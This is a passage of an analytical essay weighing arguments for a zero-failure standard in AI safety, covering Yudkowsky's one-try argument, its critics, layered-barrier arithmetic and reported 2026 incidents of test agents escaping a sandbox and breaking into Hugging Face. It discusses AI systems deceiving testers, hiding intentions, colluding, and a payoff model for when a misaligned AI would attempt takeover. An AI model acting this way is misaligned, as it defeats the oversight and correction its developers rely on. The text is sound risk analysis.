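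Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, put more emphasis on repetition. They compare ruin to the position of a gambler who has lost his whole fortune and cannot return to the game. A gambler who accepts a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin will almost certainly survive. But if the bet was reasonable once, it is reasonable again. The probability of surviving *n* such bets is

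(1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

which is 99 percent after a hundred bets, 37 percent after ten thousand, and less than one in twenty thousand after a hundred thousand. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

This conclusion depends on the risk staying about the same from bet to bet. If the risk halves each time, the total chance of ruin stays below one in five thousand, however long the gambler plays. In general, he has some chance of surviving forever as long as the risks add up to a finite number and no single bet is certain to ruin him. Repetition is therefore a strong argument against running a constant risk indefinitely. This argument matters for AI because Yampolskiy wants a system to stay safe for a century or more. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year would add up to about one in ten thousand over a hundred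 years. A target for AI therefore needs to specify a period, and the yearly risk should keep falling.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that the cost of ruin is infinite, because they measure harm by how long the destruction lasts, and ruin lasts forever. They take any gain to be finite, but by the same measure, a technology that prevented ruin would bring an infinite gain. An AI that risked ruin but could deflect a dangerous asteroid would have both an infinite cost and an infinite gain. They don't apply the infinity consistently either. They consider a rise in the probability of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30 nothing much to worry about, yet if the cost were infinite, both probabilities would be intolerable.

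Their practical rule is more moderate. If an action might do severe and widespread harm, its proponents have to show "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe, which is compatible with a near-zero target. The rule also requires people to avoid such an action, or change it until ruin is no longer possible, rather than build a flawless safety mechanism around something that could destroy the world. This fits a ban on superintelligence, or a system with too little power to do great damage, better than the zero-failure requirement.

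The rule applies only to harm that can spread everywhere. Taleb and colleagues exempt nuclear energy in small quantities because its risks are local and researchers have studied them extensively. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops because engineered plants can cross with wild ones and nobody can then separate them. Ordinary risk management is therefore enough for a program that reads X-rays in one hospital. A system that could copy itself onto computers around the world might need the stricter rule, if those copies could do enough harm. Most of the dispute would then be about what counts as a risk of ruin, which nobody can determine from the mathematics of repeated bets.

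### The dismal theorem

Another argument for treating the largest losses separately is based on uncertainty about the size of a disaster. The economist Martin Weitzman developed it for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), where he considers how much people should give up today to have a little more in a future that might be disastrous.

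If economists describe the growth of consumption with a bell curve and know how wide the curve is, extreme disasters are so improbable that they barely affect the analysis. In practice, they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in the estimate turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has a heavier tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but it stays heavier than a bell curve's for any finite number of observations.

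An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. Under the usual economic assumptions, this value rises faster towards the end of the tail than the probability falls. The expected value of one more unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and people should be willing to sacrifice almost everything today to provide it. Weitzman calls his general version of this result the dismal theorem.

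Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, offers a simpler version that makes the conditions easier to see. Let *c* be future consumption as a fraction of today's. Suppose the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to *c*^*k*, where a smaller *k* means a heavier tail. Let the value of consuming *c* be

*c*^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

where a larger α means a stronger aversion to risk. Multiplying the two shows that each low level of consumption contributes to the expected value in proportion to *c*^(*k* + 1 − α). The contributions have a finite total only if

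*k* + 2 − α > 0

With *k* = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the left side is 1, and the total is finite. If an economist first ignores outcomes below 1 percent of today's consumption and then includes those down to 0.01 percent, the total grows by only about 1 percent. With *k* = 1 and α = 3.5, the left side is −0.5. The same change makes the total eleven times larger, and including still worse outcomes keeps multiplying it. A heavy tail therefore produces the dismal result only if people are also sufficiently averse to risk.

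Nordhaus objects that the theorem treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. A society that agreed would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of a collision were 10^−1,000,000. He thinks real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive, and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. He also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If no available policy could change the probability of the very worst outcomes, those outcomes would give people no reason to choose one policy over another.

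Weitzman anticipated the complaint about infinity and avoided an infinite result by setting a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much people value the survival of civilisation. If they value it at a hundred times a person's consumption, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's level, and at a thousand times it is about 0.1 percent. The answer is then finite, but it depends heavily on a value that nobody knows how to estimate. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities.

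The objection leaves the simple ideas mostly intact. Nordhaus agrees that very unlikely disasters are sometimes extremely important, though he has not found a case where they completely dominate the analysis. For AI, the argument implies that experts who agree about all the evidence could still recommend very different near-zero targets if they assume different limits on the damage. Insurers who model cyber losses have a similar problem when they choose a cap. But a very high or uncertain loss does not by itself make zero the right target, and neither economist claims that it does.

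### Whether an AI could do that much damage

These arguments matter for premise 4 only if a failure of a general AI could cause that much damage. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predicted in 2016 that failures would become more frequent and more severe in proportion to AI systems' capability. Yampolskiy relied on the same link between capability and damage in his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

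A system's capability determines the most damage it could do, not how much it does in an ordinary failure. A surgeon can kill a patient, but most surgical mistakes are much less serious. This does not refute premise 4, which concerns what could happen, but it leaves open how likely the worst case is.

When asked how a superintelligence might kill everyone, Yampolskiy mentions nanotechnology, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons, but says that the machine would come up with something new. He compares us to squirrels, who could never think of all the ways humans could kill. Fridman argues that the number of ways to commit mass murder is limited and that people could prepare for them. Yampolskiy's analogy is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the upper limit of the damage, but it is not evidence that a superintelligence would be able to kill everyone.

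AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists more specific routes from superhuman ability to power. An AI might destroy humanity quickly through exceptional skill at scheming or designing technology. It might also find a destructive idea that a mind only slightly better than ours could discover. Or it could gradually gather power and resources until people no longer controlled the future.

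Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the assumption that ability brings power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Ancient and modern humans are biologically very similar, but modern humans can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Their greater power therefore did not require greater innate intelligence. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, explains that people who fear superintelligence tend to treat more capable models as more powerful almost by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor treat gaining power as a separate step, which institutions, incentives and regulation can influence. For example, an AI that is brilliant at choosing investments cannot simply empty the fund's accounts if it can only send recommendations to a human trader.

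The journalist Timothy B. Lee had made a related case at Vox in 2014. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarised his five reasons for doubting a machine takeover. The first was that genuine intelligence takes more than computing power. Another was that relationships matter more than intelligence for gaining power. A president is rarely the cleverest person in the country, and can do very little unless thousands of other people cooperate. An AI that wanted to rule would also need people to cooperate, at least until machines could do their work.

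The point about ancient humans can also support the other side. If knowledge and tools made people powerful, then a machine that discovers knowledge and designs tools much faster than people do could make somebody very powerful very quickly. The institutions that are supposed to prevent this may choose not to. According to dkalish, one reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that profit and the race between the United States and China will overcome obstacles to using AI in the real world. The investment fund might let its AI trade directly because a competitor already does.

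Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Critics say both predictions have already failed or soon will. Very persuasive machines would weaken Lee's argument, because they could recruit allies more easily. But an AI that wins most debates might still have trouble persuading an army to obey it. A writer at The Deep Dish describes an explosion in AI capabilities, yet reports becoming much less worried about a takeover over the same period.

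The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence confers, whether people or machines use it. He thinks this debate focuses too much on whether machines will escape human control. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology, easy to make and use, that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. The claim that one exists is his version of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

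Nielsen admits that nobody knows of such a recipe. One candidate is an engineered virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. It may be impossible to make, but scientists have accidentally engineered a mousepox virus that killed every mouse they had vaccinated against mousepox. Another candidate is a bacterium made of mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. A superintelligence might discover a recipe centuries earlier than people would, and then help someone with no expertise to use it. A well-behaved model could refuse, but people can build models that don't. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to be much more helpful for making pandemic agents.

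If Nielsen is right, zero failures would not be enough to keep people safe. A system whose safety mechanisms all worked perfectly might still obey an owner who wanted a weapon. And one company's perfect record would not stop a less careful company from selling the same capability.

Nielsen's main historical example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 members, some with scientific training, and according to a historian he cites, police found enough sarin nerve gas to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, which supports the sceptics' view that having a destructive capability is very different from using it successfully. But among other things, the cult lacked competence, which Nielsen fears a superintelligence would supply.

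Nielsen takes especially seriously the sceptical reply that governments, helped by AI, could control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and use the police and intelligence services to find people like the leaders of Aum. People have dealt with the problems of thousands of inventions in roughly this way, and he expects it to go on working in the short term. He doubts that it would work if dangerous capabilities appeared suddenly. Even experts can fail to foresee them, as Admiral William Leahy did when he told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on institutions, so much of the disagreement is about whether institutions can adapt as fast as dangerous knowledge spreads. Nielsen compares the current argument to climate science in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists reached opposite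 conclusions from different toy models.

Nielsen's definition of a recipe for ruin also covers events that fall short of premise 4. If a virus killed 90 percent of people, about 800 million would survive, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. Nielsen groups such catastrophes with extinction because war and the collapse of infrastructure might kill the survivors too. But a virus cannot seek out people on remote islands, while a hostile superintelligence perhaps could. The claim that everybody might lose everything is therefore easier to defend for an AI that pursues its own goals than for a weapon that an AI helps someone make.

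Some security experts reason about catastrophic technology in much the same way. Bruce Schneier, whom Yampolskiy and Spellchecker quote on the limits of security technology, argues in his 2022 essay *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* that attack technologies develop faster than defences, and that this becomes fatal once a small group can "irrecoverably destroy the species". He expects that if such a group can do it, sooner or later one will. He blames the "six-sigma guy", a person six standard deviations from the average. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion is that far out in a given direction, or about eight people worldwide, and a defender would have to stop all of them.

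Schneier's examples are biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change, and he qualifies cyberattacks with "maybe someday". He evidently does not think that his own field's tolerance for successful attacks should extend to every technology. But his prediction that somebody will eventually succeed has the same weakness as the argument about the gambler. It holds if the chance of success stays roughly constant from year to year, but may fail if the police keep getting better at finding those eight people.

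## Whether a failure leaves a second chance

Yampolskiy's second premise is that a defender can try again after a security failure, while the makers of a general AI get only one chance. The size of a loss does not determine whether there is a second chance. A company may lose a fortune in a breach and then improve its security, while a small mistake can be permanent if it breaks the equipment needed to repair it.

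### How security learns from failure

Suppose a researcher notices that anyone who types a very long name into an online shop's order form can read other people's orders. She normally tells the software company privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to fix the flaw before she publishes the details. The company releases a fix, called a patch, and the shops that use the software install it. Other programmers read her account and look for the same mistake in their own work. If thieves found the flaw before she did, somebody also has to replace the stolen passwords and card numbers.

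A security failure leaves a second chance only if several conditions hold. Somebody must notice the attack and have records that show what happened. The company must still control the channel through which it delivers patches. Anything stolen must be replaceable, like a password rather than a fingerprint. The next attack must come after people have had time to install the patch, and it must resemble the last one closely enough for the patch to help. Attackers sometimes remove one of these conditions. NotPetya, for example, first spread through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program, which the vendor would normally have used to deliver patches.

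Defenders may also have less time in future. In a blog post, Schneier discusses Mythos, an AI model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. He writes that finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing one, which makes the near future more dangerous. In the long run he expects defenders with AI to have the advantage, because AI systems will also get better at writing secure software.

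A small firm that goes bankrupt after a ransomware attack gets no second chance, but thousands of other firms can learn from what happened to it. Premise 2 therefore holds for security as a field but not always for individual victims. The worry with AI is that a failure might leave nobody to learn from it.

### The one-try argument

The best-known version of this worry comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. A try is critical if the system is capable enough to kill everyone if alignment fails. The argument does not depend on any particular weapon. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that can design deadly microscopic machines and pay someone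 to assemble them, and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

He attributes most of the danger to the lack of retries. If people could go back four years each time an AI destroyed the world, he thinks they would work out within a century which ideas were sound. He also thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contained all the simple methods that work.

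Unlike Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky says that nothing in his list is impossible in principle, and he sets a far looser standard. He would accept a powerful AI that did some vital task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. The one-try argument implies that a method has to work on the first try, but not how likely it must be to work, so it does not lead to the zero-failure requirement by itself.

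*AGI Ruin* grants that people can still gather "all sorts of information" by practising on weaker systems, but gives several reasons to expect trouble when they apply it to more capable ones. Developers have to train an AI where its mistakes are harmless, and the training then has to hold where mistakes would do harm. A more capable system also has options that a weaker one lacks, so it may show new problems, or old ones that a patch had seemed to fix.

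Deception is Yudkowsky's main example. At some level of capability, an AI may start to behave well in order to fool the people testing it. If deception appears neither unusually early nor unusually late compared with other problems, about half of those problems will first arise in systems that already deceive their testers. Researchers could try to provoke these problems early in a laboratory, but that would be enough only if they foresaw all the dangerous ones, reproduced them faithfully in a weaker system, and found solutions that still worked in a stronger one.

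Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Clara Collier's review *More Was Possible* (2025), they write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Their chapter "A Cursed Problem" draws partly on computer security. A summary by Peter Wildeford, which a MIRI researcher reproduces in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), compares the task to coaching a high-school student to secure a computer against the NSA, America's electronic spying agency, on his first try. The student can't learn the way professional defenders did, by losing to such opponents many times.

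### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published in 2026, defends the argument with cases from history. The first is Viking 1, a NASA lander that had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Nobody could go and repair it, but its engineers had foreseen that something would go wrong and had built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from running down too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, including any to correct the mistake, and nobody regained contact.

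Yudkowsky concludes that being able to send repairs does not remove the underlying problem of distance, just as wings don't remove an aeroplane's weight, which is still there if they fail. AI developers also depend on being able to make repairs. They can switch off, retrain or replace a model, as long as it does not resist or hide its faults. Training that accidentally taught a model to conceal its aims would resemble the battery update, because it would damage the developers' ability to discover that the model needed retraining.

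The aeroplane comparison is also encouraging. Aeroplanes are still heavy enough to fall, yet they very rarely do. Engineers may be able to keep accidents rare even when they can never remove the danger, if they understand it well and have had many flights to learn from.

Yudkowsky's next case shows that even a thorough understanding of a system may not prevent its failure. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million. It flew for 330 days and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that a valve had let small amounts of fuel and oxidiser vapour leak into the feed lines, where the vapours collected for eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from and vacuum chambers for testing, and it knew the relevant physics almost exactly. But no test on Earth reproduced eleven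 months of slow leakage without gravity.

Yudkowsky points out that AI researchers understand what happens inside their models far less well than NASA understood conditions in space. A clever enough AI might also behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a valve. These differences make the comparison with AI more worrying. It is less worrying in another respect, because NASA could try again, and it later flew copies of several of Mars Observer's lost instruments on another probe. Yudkowsky agrees that Mars Observer was a single try only for the people who had staked their careers on it.

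His third case is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. The forts had air conditioning and underground railways, and would have worked very well in the First World War. They left a gap at the Ardennes, a forested region. French commanders expected an invader to take at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week, which would have given them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army crossed faster than the French had planned for, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

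This case supports the claim that a country may not get to fight a lost war again. It is weaker evidence that nobody can learn enough beforehand. Yudkowsky mentions that the French had ignored some war games which suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes, so the lesson was available before the critical try. Germany also had only one try at the invasion, and it succeeded, so we can infer little about how likely failure is from the fact that it would be final.

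### The fallacy of composition

Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who makes true claims about a future war with Germany but wrongly denies that France gets only one try at it. The official says that French and German soldiers will clash many times, and that the country will not fall when a single Frenchman dies. The official also says that German battalions will cross the border one after another, so France can learn as the invasion proceeds.

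The official has committed the fallacy of composition, which is inferring that a whole has some property because its parts have it. Yudkowsky's example is a new company that makes running shoes. Its designers can make bad shoes until they produce a good one, but the founders get one try at the company because they eventually run out of money. Likewise, developers might correct a thousand faults in their AI systems and then fail to correct one that lets a superintelligence take control. The thousand corrections would not show that the project as a whole could recover from failure.

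Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to plans for a safety net. Suppose somebody proposes to build several superintelligences so that the others will stop any one that turns on people. He thinks this would fail because the machines could do better by striking a bargain among themselves. He also points out that even if the plan is a good one, nobody gets to try another if it fails.

This reply is correct, but it makes the claim of a single try very easy to satisfy. One commenter on the post asks whether people would have more than one try against any threat of extinction, and mentions a giant asteroid. If astronomers see the asteroid ten years ahead, people can send a spacecraft to deflect it and send another if the first one misses. If they see it a month ahead, people may not manage even one attempt. In both cases, failing to deflect it in the end would kill everybody. The cases differ in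 how many useful attempts people can make before that point, and the fallacy of composition has no bearing on that number.

The charge is also fair only against critics who repeat the official's mistake by inferring from survivable small failures that all failures are survivable. Critics can avoid that mistake and still argue that small failures teach lessons that make the large one less likely. For example, shoe companies whose designers learn quickly from bad shoes go bankrupt less often.

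### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, makes this second kind of claim. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but says Yudkowsky often shifts from that to the different claim that people "can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures before the critical try". He writes that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on, and clear standards, not yet met, for understanding the inside of a model. He expects them to learn a great deal by ordinary trial and error.

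Christiano thinks having only one try is a bigger problem for institutions than for scientists. People usually settle technical disputes after they see something fail. But a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force it to solve the problem until it is too late. Researchers might have the right experiments available and managers might proceed without running them, much as the French high command failed to make use of its war games.

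He also answers the point about deception, arguing that researchers can study it in weaker systems before it becomes dangerous. If they fail to solve it, they lose, whatever problems it hides. If they solve it, they can study those problems with systems that no longer deceive them. So the fact that deception hides half of the problems hardly changes the overall chance of success. This is persuasive if deception can be solved completely and people can tell when it has been. A solution that removed only the clumsy lies would leave researchers wrongly believing that they could see the remaining problems.

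Defenders of the 2026 post reply that Yudkowsky has always asked whether people can learn enough, and never said they could learn nothing. *AGI Ruin* supports them in its wording, since it allows for gathering information, though most of what it adds about that information is discouraging. Christiano's objection applies more strongly to Yampolskiy's version of premise 2, which says that with general AI nobody gets to learn from failure. That could be true only of the final failure. If earlier failures teach useful lessons, a rule that allowed no failures in any general AI, however weak, would try to prevent events people could learn from.

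In a comment under the 2026 post, the researcher Sam Marks treats the disagreement as a matter of degree. He agrees that there will be critical tries, but expects the chance of catastrophe at each one to depend heavily on the work people have done with weaker AI, including alignment research, stronger societal defences, and research by the weaker systems themselves. How much this work helps depends on how long people have those systems, how well they use the time, and how closely the weak systems resemble the strong ones. Marks thinks Yudkowsky's historical cases show only that preparation can fall short, not how much it would help with AI.

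### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

Collier, a journalist and editor who shares the general worry about superintelligence, thinks the one-try argument works only if AI capability jumps. Yudkowsky long expected a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from well below human ability to far above it, perhaps by improving itself. After such a jump, today's models may be too unlike the dangerous one to teach us much. Collier concludes that people will have more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She adds that AI has spent plenty of time between the ability of a village idiot and that of Einstein, though Yudkowsky once predicted it would spend almost none.

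On this view, "the last try" would be a better name than "the first critical try". Developers release a flawed model, see how it misbehaves, and correct the next one. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became hostile and jealous in conversations with users. Later chatbots rarely behaved this way. If AI gains influence gradually, as a generation of unusually gifted people might come to run companies and governments, there may never be one machine on which everything depends.

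*Contra Collier on IABIED*, by a MIRI researcher, replies that having only one shot does not depend on the speed of progress. People would have only one shot at stopping an asteroid headed for Earth, however much they already knew about spacecraft, because a miss would kill everyone. Slower progress helps by allowing more practice, but the practice only counts if "the work we do to align AIs on Monday" is still relevant on Tuesday. Catching a weak AI in a failed attempt to seize power teaches people something useful, but it gives them no experience with an AI that would succeed.

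In a comment on this reply, Collier weakened her claim that the book requires an explosive takeoff, saying instead that it requires a fairly radical break between the first dangerous system and its predecessors. In the book's takeover story, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight, decides that it wants new skills, and finds a way around its training. Collier asks why lessons from current models wouldn't help people contain Sable if it merely does more of what those models already do. She also doubts that there is a definite level of intelligence at which a machine can take over the world. Many AI systems might surpass human experts and still be unable to take over the world alone, and the outcome would then depend on how people and other AI systems responded.

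Her complaint is mostly about certainty. She says she would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, another reviewer is similarly sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but not to the same claim without that qualification. Since AI research will continue until superintelligence arrives, the techniques available then may be better.

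Christiano expects AI to get gradually better at improving itself. He denies that developers will ever need a method to keep working across one drastic jump in capability, because they can keep training their systems as capability rises. Yet he doesn't expect much time between weak AI and very strong AI, and he thinks an AI coup could be abrupt. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that the two men differ mainly over how hard it is to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people. If nobody stops there, capability can still jump suddenly after a period of gradual progress.

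### How smooth progress could bring sudden betrayal

The best reply to Collier concerns motives. Yudkowsky says that you can't find out whether a man can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending him ten. He returns the ten dollars because they aren't worth the trouble of stealing, and he doesn't need to become any smarter to recognize when the sum is worth stealing.

A simple calculation shows what this means for AI. Suppose that a misaligned AI would gain *G* from seizing power and would lose *C* if people caught it trying, both measured by its own goals. If its chance of success is *p*, it does better by trying when

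*pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or in other words *p* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

Even if *p* rises smoothly as the system becomes more capable, the system's behaviour changes suddenly. It does nothing suspicious until *p* passes the threshold, and then it tries. Yudkowsky is therefore right that continuous progress is compatible with a sudden change in the one respect that matters.

But the calculation also supports Collier, depending on the threshold. If the machine would lose only a ninth as much by getting caught as it hopes to gain by succeeding, it will try as soon as its chance of success passes 10 percent. That first attempt will fail about nine times in ten, so people will probably get a second chance. If it would lose 99 times as much as it hopes to gain, it will wait until its chance is above 99 percent, and people almost certainly won't get a second chance. A machine that overestimates its chances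 will try too early, and so may one that expects its developers to replace it next year. With many AI systems in use, the boldest or most mistaken is likely to try first. Even so, a failed coup might not frighten people into changing course.

Waiting also requires a machine to conceal its intentions, and perhaps its abilities. Christiano thinks hiding abilities would be difficult, because developers constantly train their models to do impressive things, and this training would weed out a model that held back. But a model could still hide its intentions while showing everything it can do.

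### When there are several critical tries

Commenting on the 2026 post, someone from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that there will probably be several decisive moments, whereas "first try" and "last try" both imply only one. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, each generation could betray people directly or build a successor that does. The series of decisive moments ends only when some generation finds a method that keeps all later ones aligned.

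The commenter would give people about a two-thirds chance of passing a single critical try. With two independent tries, the chance of passing both is (2/3)², or 44 percent, and with four it is about 20 percent. But the tries may not be independent. If every generation relies on the same method, and that method either works every time or fails the first time, the chance of survival stays at two-thirds however many tries there are. The commenter actually forecasts an 80 or 90 percent chance of failure if companies race each other through this period, mainly because a company in a race will not stop for a year to test its work.

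The same comment usefully splits the phrase "first critical try" into its parts. A try can be more or less of a first. Sending a rocket into orbit when no rocket has ever left the atmosphere is very much a first try, while sending new astronauts to a space station in a capsule of a design that has already made the trip ten times is hardly one at all. Developers can make a try less of a first by testing the AI in conditions very like the real ones, provided it can't tell the difference. Meeting that condition is the hard part, and engineers of rockets and cars don't have to worry about it. Developers can also make a try less critical by surrounding the AI with other safeguards, so that a mistake is survivable. Methods for reading a model's internal workings could also help, since they might reveal a plot while people could still stop it.

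### Evidence that would favour each side

The dispute is about how well lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, and researchers can partly test this. They could take safety methods developed using only models from two years ago and apply them, unchanged, to a current model. They could also record predictions of how the next model will misbehave and compare them with what happens. If the old methods keep working and the predictions come true through several large gains in capability, Christiano and Collier have the better case. Yudkowsky has the better case if methods that seemed settled keep failing with each new generation, if serious problems appear without milder versions first, or if a model interferes with the monitoring and retraining that developers would use to correct it.

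Good behaviour is poor evidence for either side, because a patient, misaligned AI would behave as well as an aligned one while it was too weak to win. Clumsy misbehaviour is more informative. If weak systems often try to deceive people or escape their control and get caught, that is alarming in itself, but it suggests that dangerous motives show up early, while people can still study them. A model that behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because it would already be behaving differently depending on the stakes.

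## The steps from a successful attack to a catastrophe

In most systems, several more things have to go wrong after the safety mechanisms fail before there is a catastrophe. Yampolskiy's third premise, however, is that a general AI is either safe and under control or it is not. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker add in a footnote that long-term AI safety seems unable to succeed, but also "doesn't have the luxury of a partial fail". On this view, a catastrophe follows as soon as the safety mechanisms fail.

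Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out computer tasks by itself, to tidy up its files. The agent mistakes the customer database for an old copy and tries to delete it. A permission check should block the deletion, but a technician has set it up wrongly, so the database is deleted and the company cannot fill its orders. The company can restore the records by the evening if it has a backup, but otherwise they are permanently lost.

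In this story, an error occurs, a safety mechanism fails, harm follows, and the harm becomes irreversible. An attack can start the same sequence, for example if a thief tricks the agent into deleting the database.

The sequence can also stop early. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. If a contractor made a request that the filters should have blocked, that was a safety failure, but harm would also have required a useful answer and someone able and willing to act on it.

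### Which event must never happen

Suppose that an AI system faces 1,000 attacks and errors a year. One in 100 gets past the safety mechanisms, one in ten of those does harm, and one in 1,000 of the harmful events is irreversible. The expected number of irreversible losses per year is then

1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000

The operator should expect ten safety failures a year, but only one irreversible loss in a thousand years. Halving any of the four numbers would halve the risk. The operator could discourage attacks, improve the safety mechanisms, give the system less power to do harm, or keep better backups.

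In effect, the third premise is that the last two fractions are both close to 1 for a superintelligence, so almost any failure would do harm that nobody could undo. To keep the risk at one in a thousand per year, the safety mechanisms would then have to be 10,000 times as reliable, letting through only one attempt in a million instead of one in 100, because nothing else would limit the damage. For a weaker system, the last two fractions may be small, so an operator could tolerate some safety failures without a catastrophe.

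Yampolskiy fears irreversible harm, but he demands zero safety failures of any kind. Demanding zero attempts at misuse would be unrealistic, because nobody can stop people from trying. Almost everyone would like zero irreversible catastrophes, and demanding zero safety failures is one way to pursue that goal. It makes most sense if people cannot limit the harm after a failure.

The wording also leaves open whether an attack has to get past one safety barrier or all of them to count as a failure. If getting past one is enough, adding barriers makes the requirement harder to meet. When each barrier has a failure rate of 1 percent, an attempt that tests four of them has a nearly 4 percent chance of getting past at least one, compared with 1 percent for a single barrier. A developer who wanted to minimize the failure count would remove three of the barriers, which would be absurd. The requirement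 is more reasonable if it means that nothing may ever get past all the barriers.

### Barriers that fail together

Suppose a laboratory protects an AI system with four barriers: training that makes the model refuse dangerous tasks, a filter that checks what it produces, a sandbox (an isolated computer environment), and a person who watches the logs. Each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all four fail together with a probability of

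(1/100)⁴ = 1/100,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a single cause that disables all four at once. That cause then arises once in every 1,000 attempts. The barriers also fail together by coincidence about once in 150 million attempts, which hardly affects the total. All four therefore fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, 100,000 times as often as before.

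Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The three extra barriers make the laboratory only ten times safer than it would be with one. A fifth barrier with the same weakness would add almost nothing. Removing shared causes would help more, but to get close to the original figure, the laboratory would have to ensure that they account for no more than about one barrier failure in a million.

Both calculations assume that an attacker has to get through all the barriers in a single attempt. A patient attacker may be able to break them one at a time. If each try has a one-in-100 chance of success and every broken barrier stays broken, the attacker needs an average of 100 tries per barrier, or 400 for all four, even though the barriers fail independently.

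The defender can prevent this by noticing the failed tries. Suppose that each failed try has a probability *d* of alerting somebody who then ends the attack for good. The attacker's chance of getting past one barrier is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99*d*)

and raising this to the fourth power gives the chance of getting past all four.

| Failed tries that lead somebody to end the attack | Chance of getting past all four barriers |
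|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 6.5 million |
| All | 1 in 100 million |

So protection depends at least as much on detection as on the strength of the barriers. It also depends on how people respond to alerts, since an alert that nobody acts on has no effect on *d*.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against outsiders during tests of the agents' hacking skills. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents based on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

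OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

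According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also took over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but did not affect its products or customers' data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets.

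Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI systems and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

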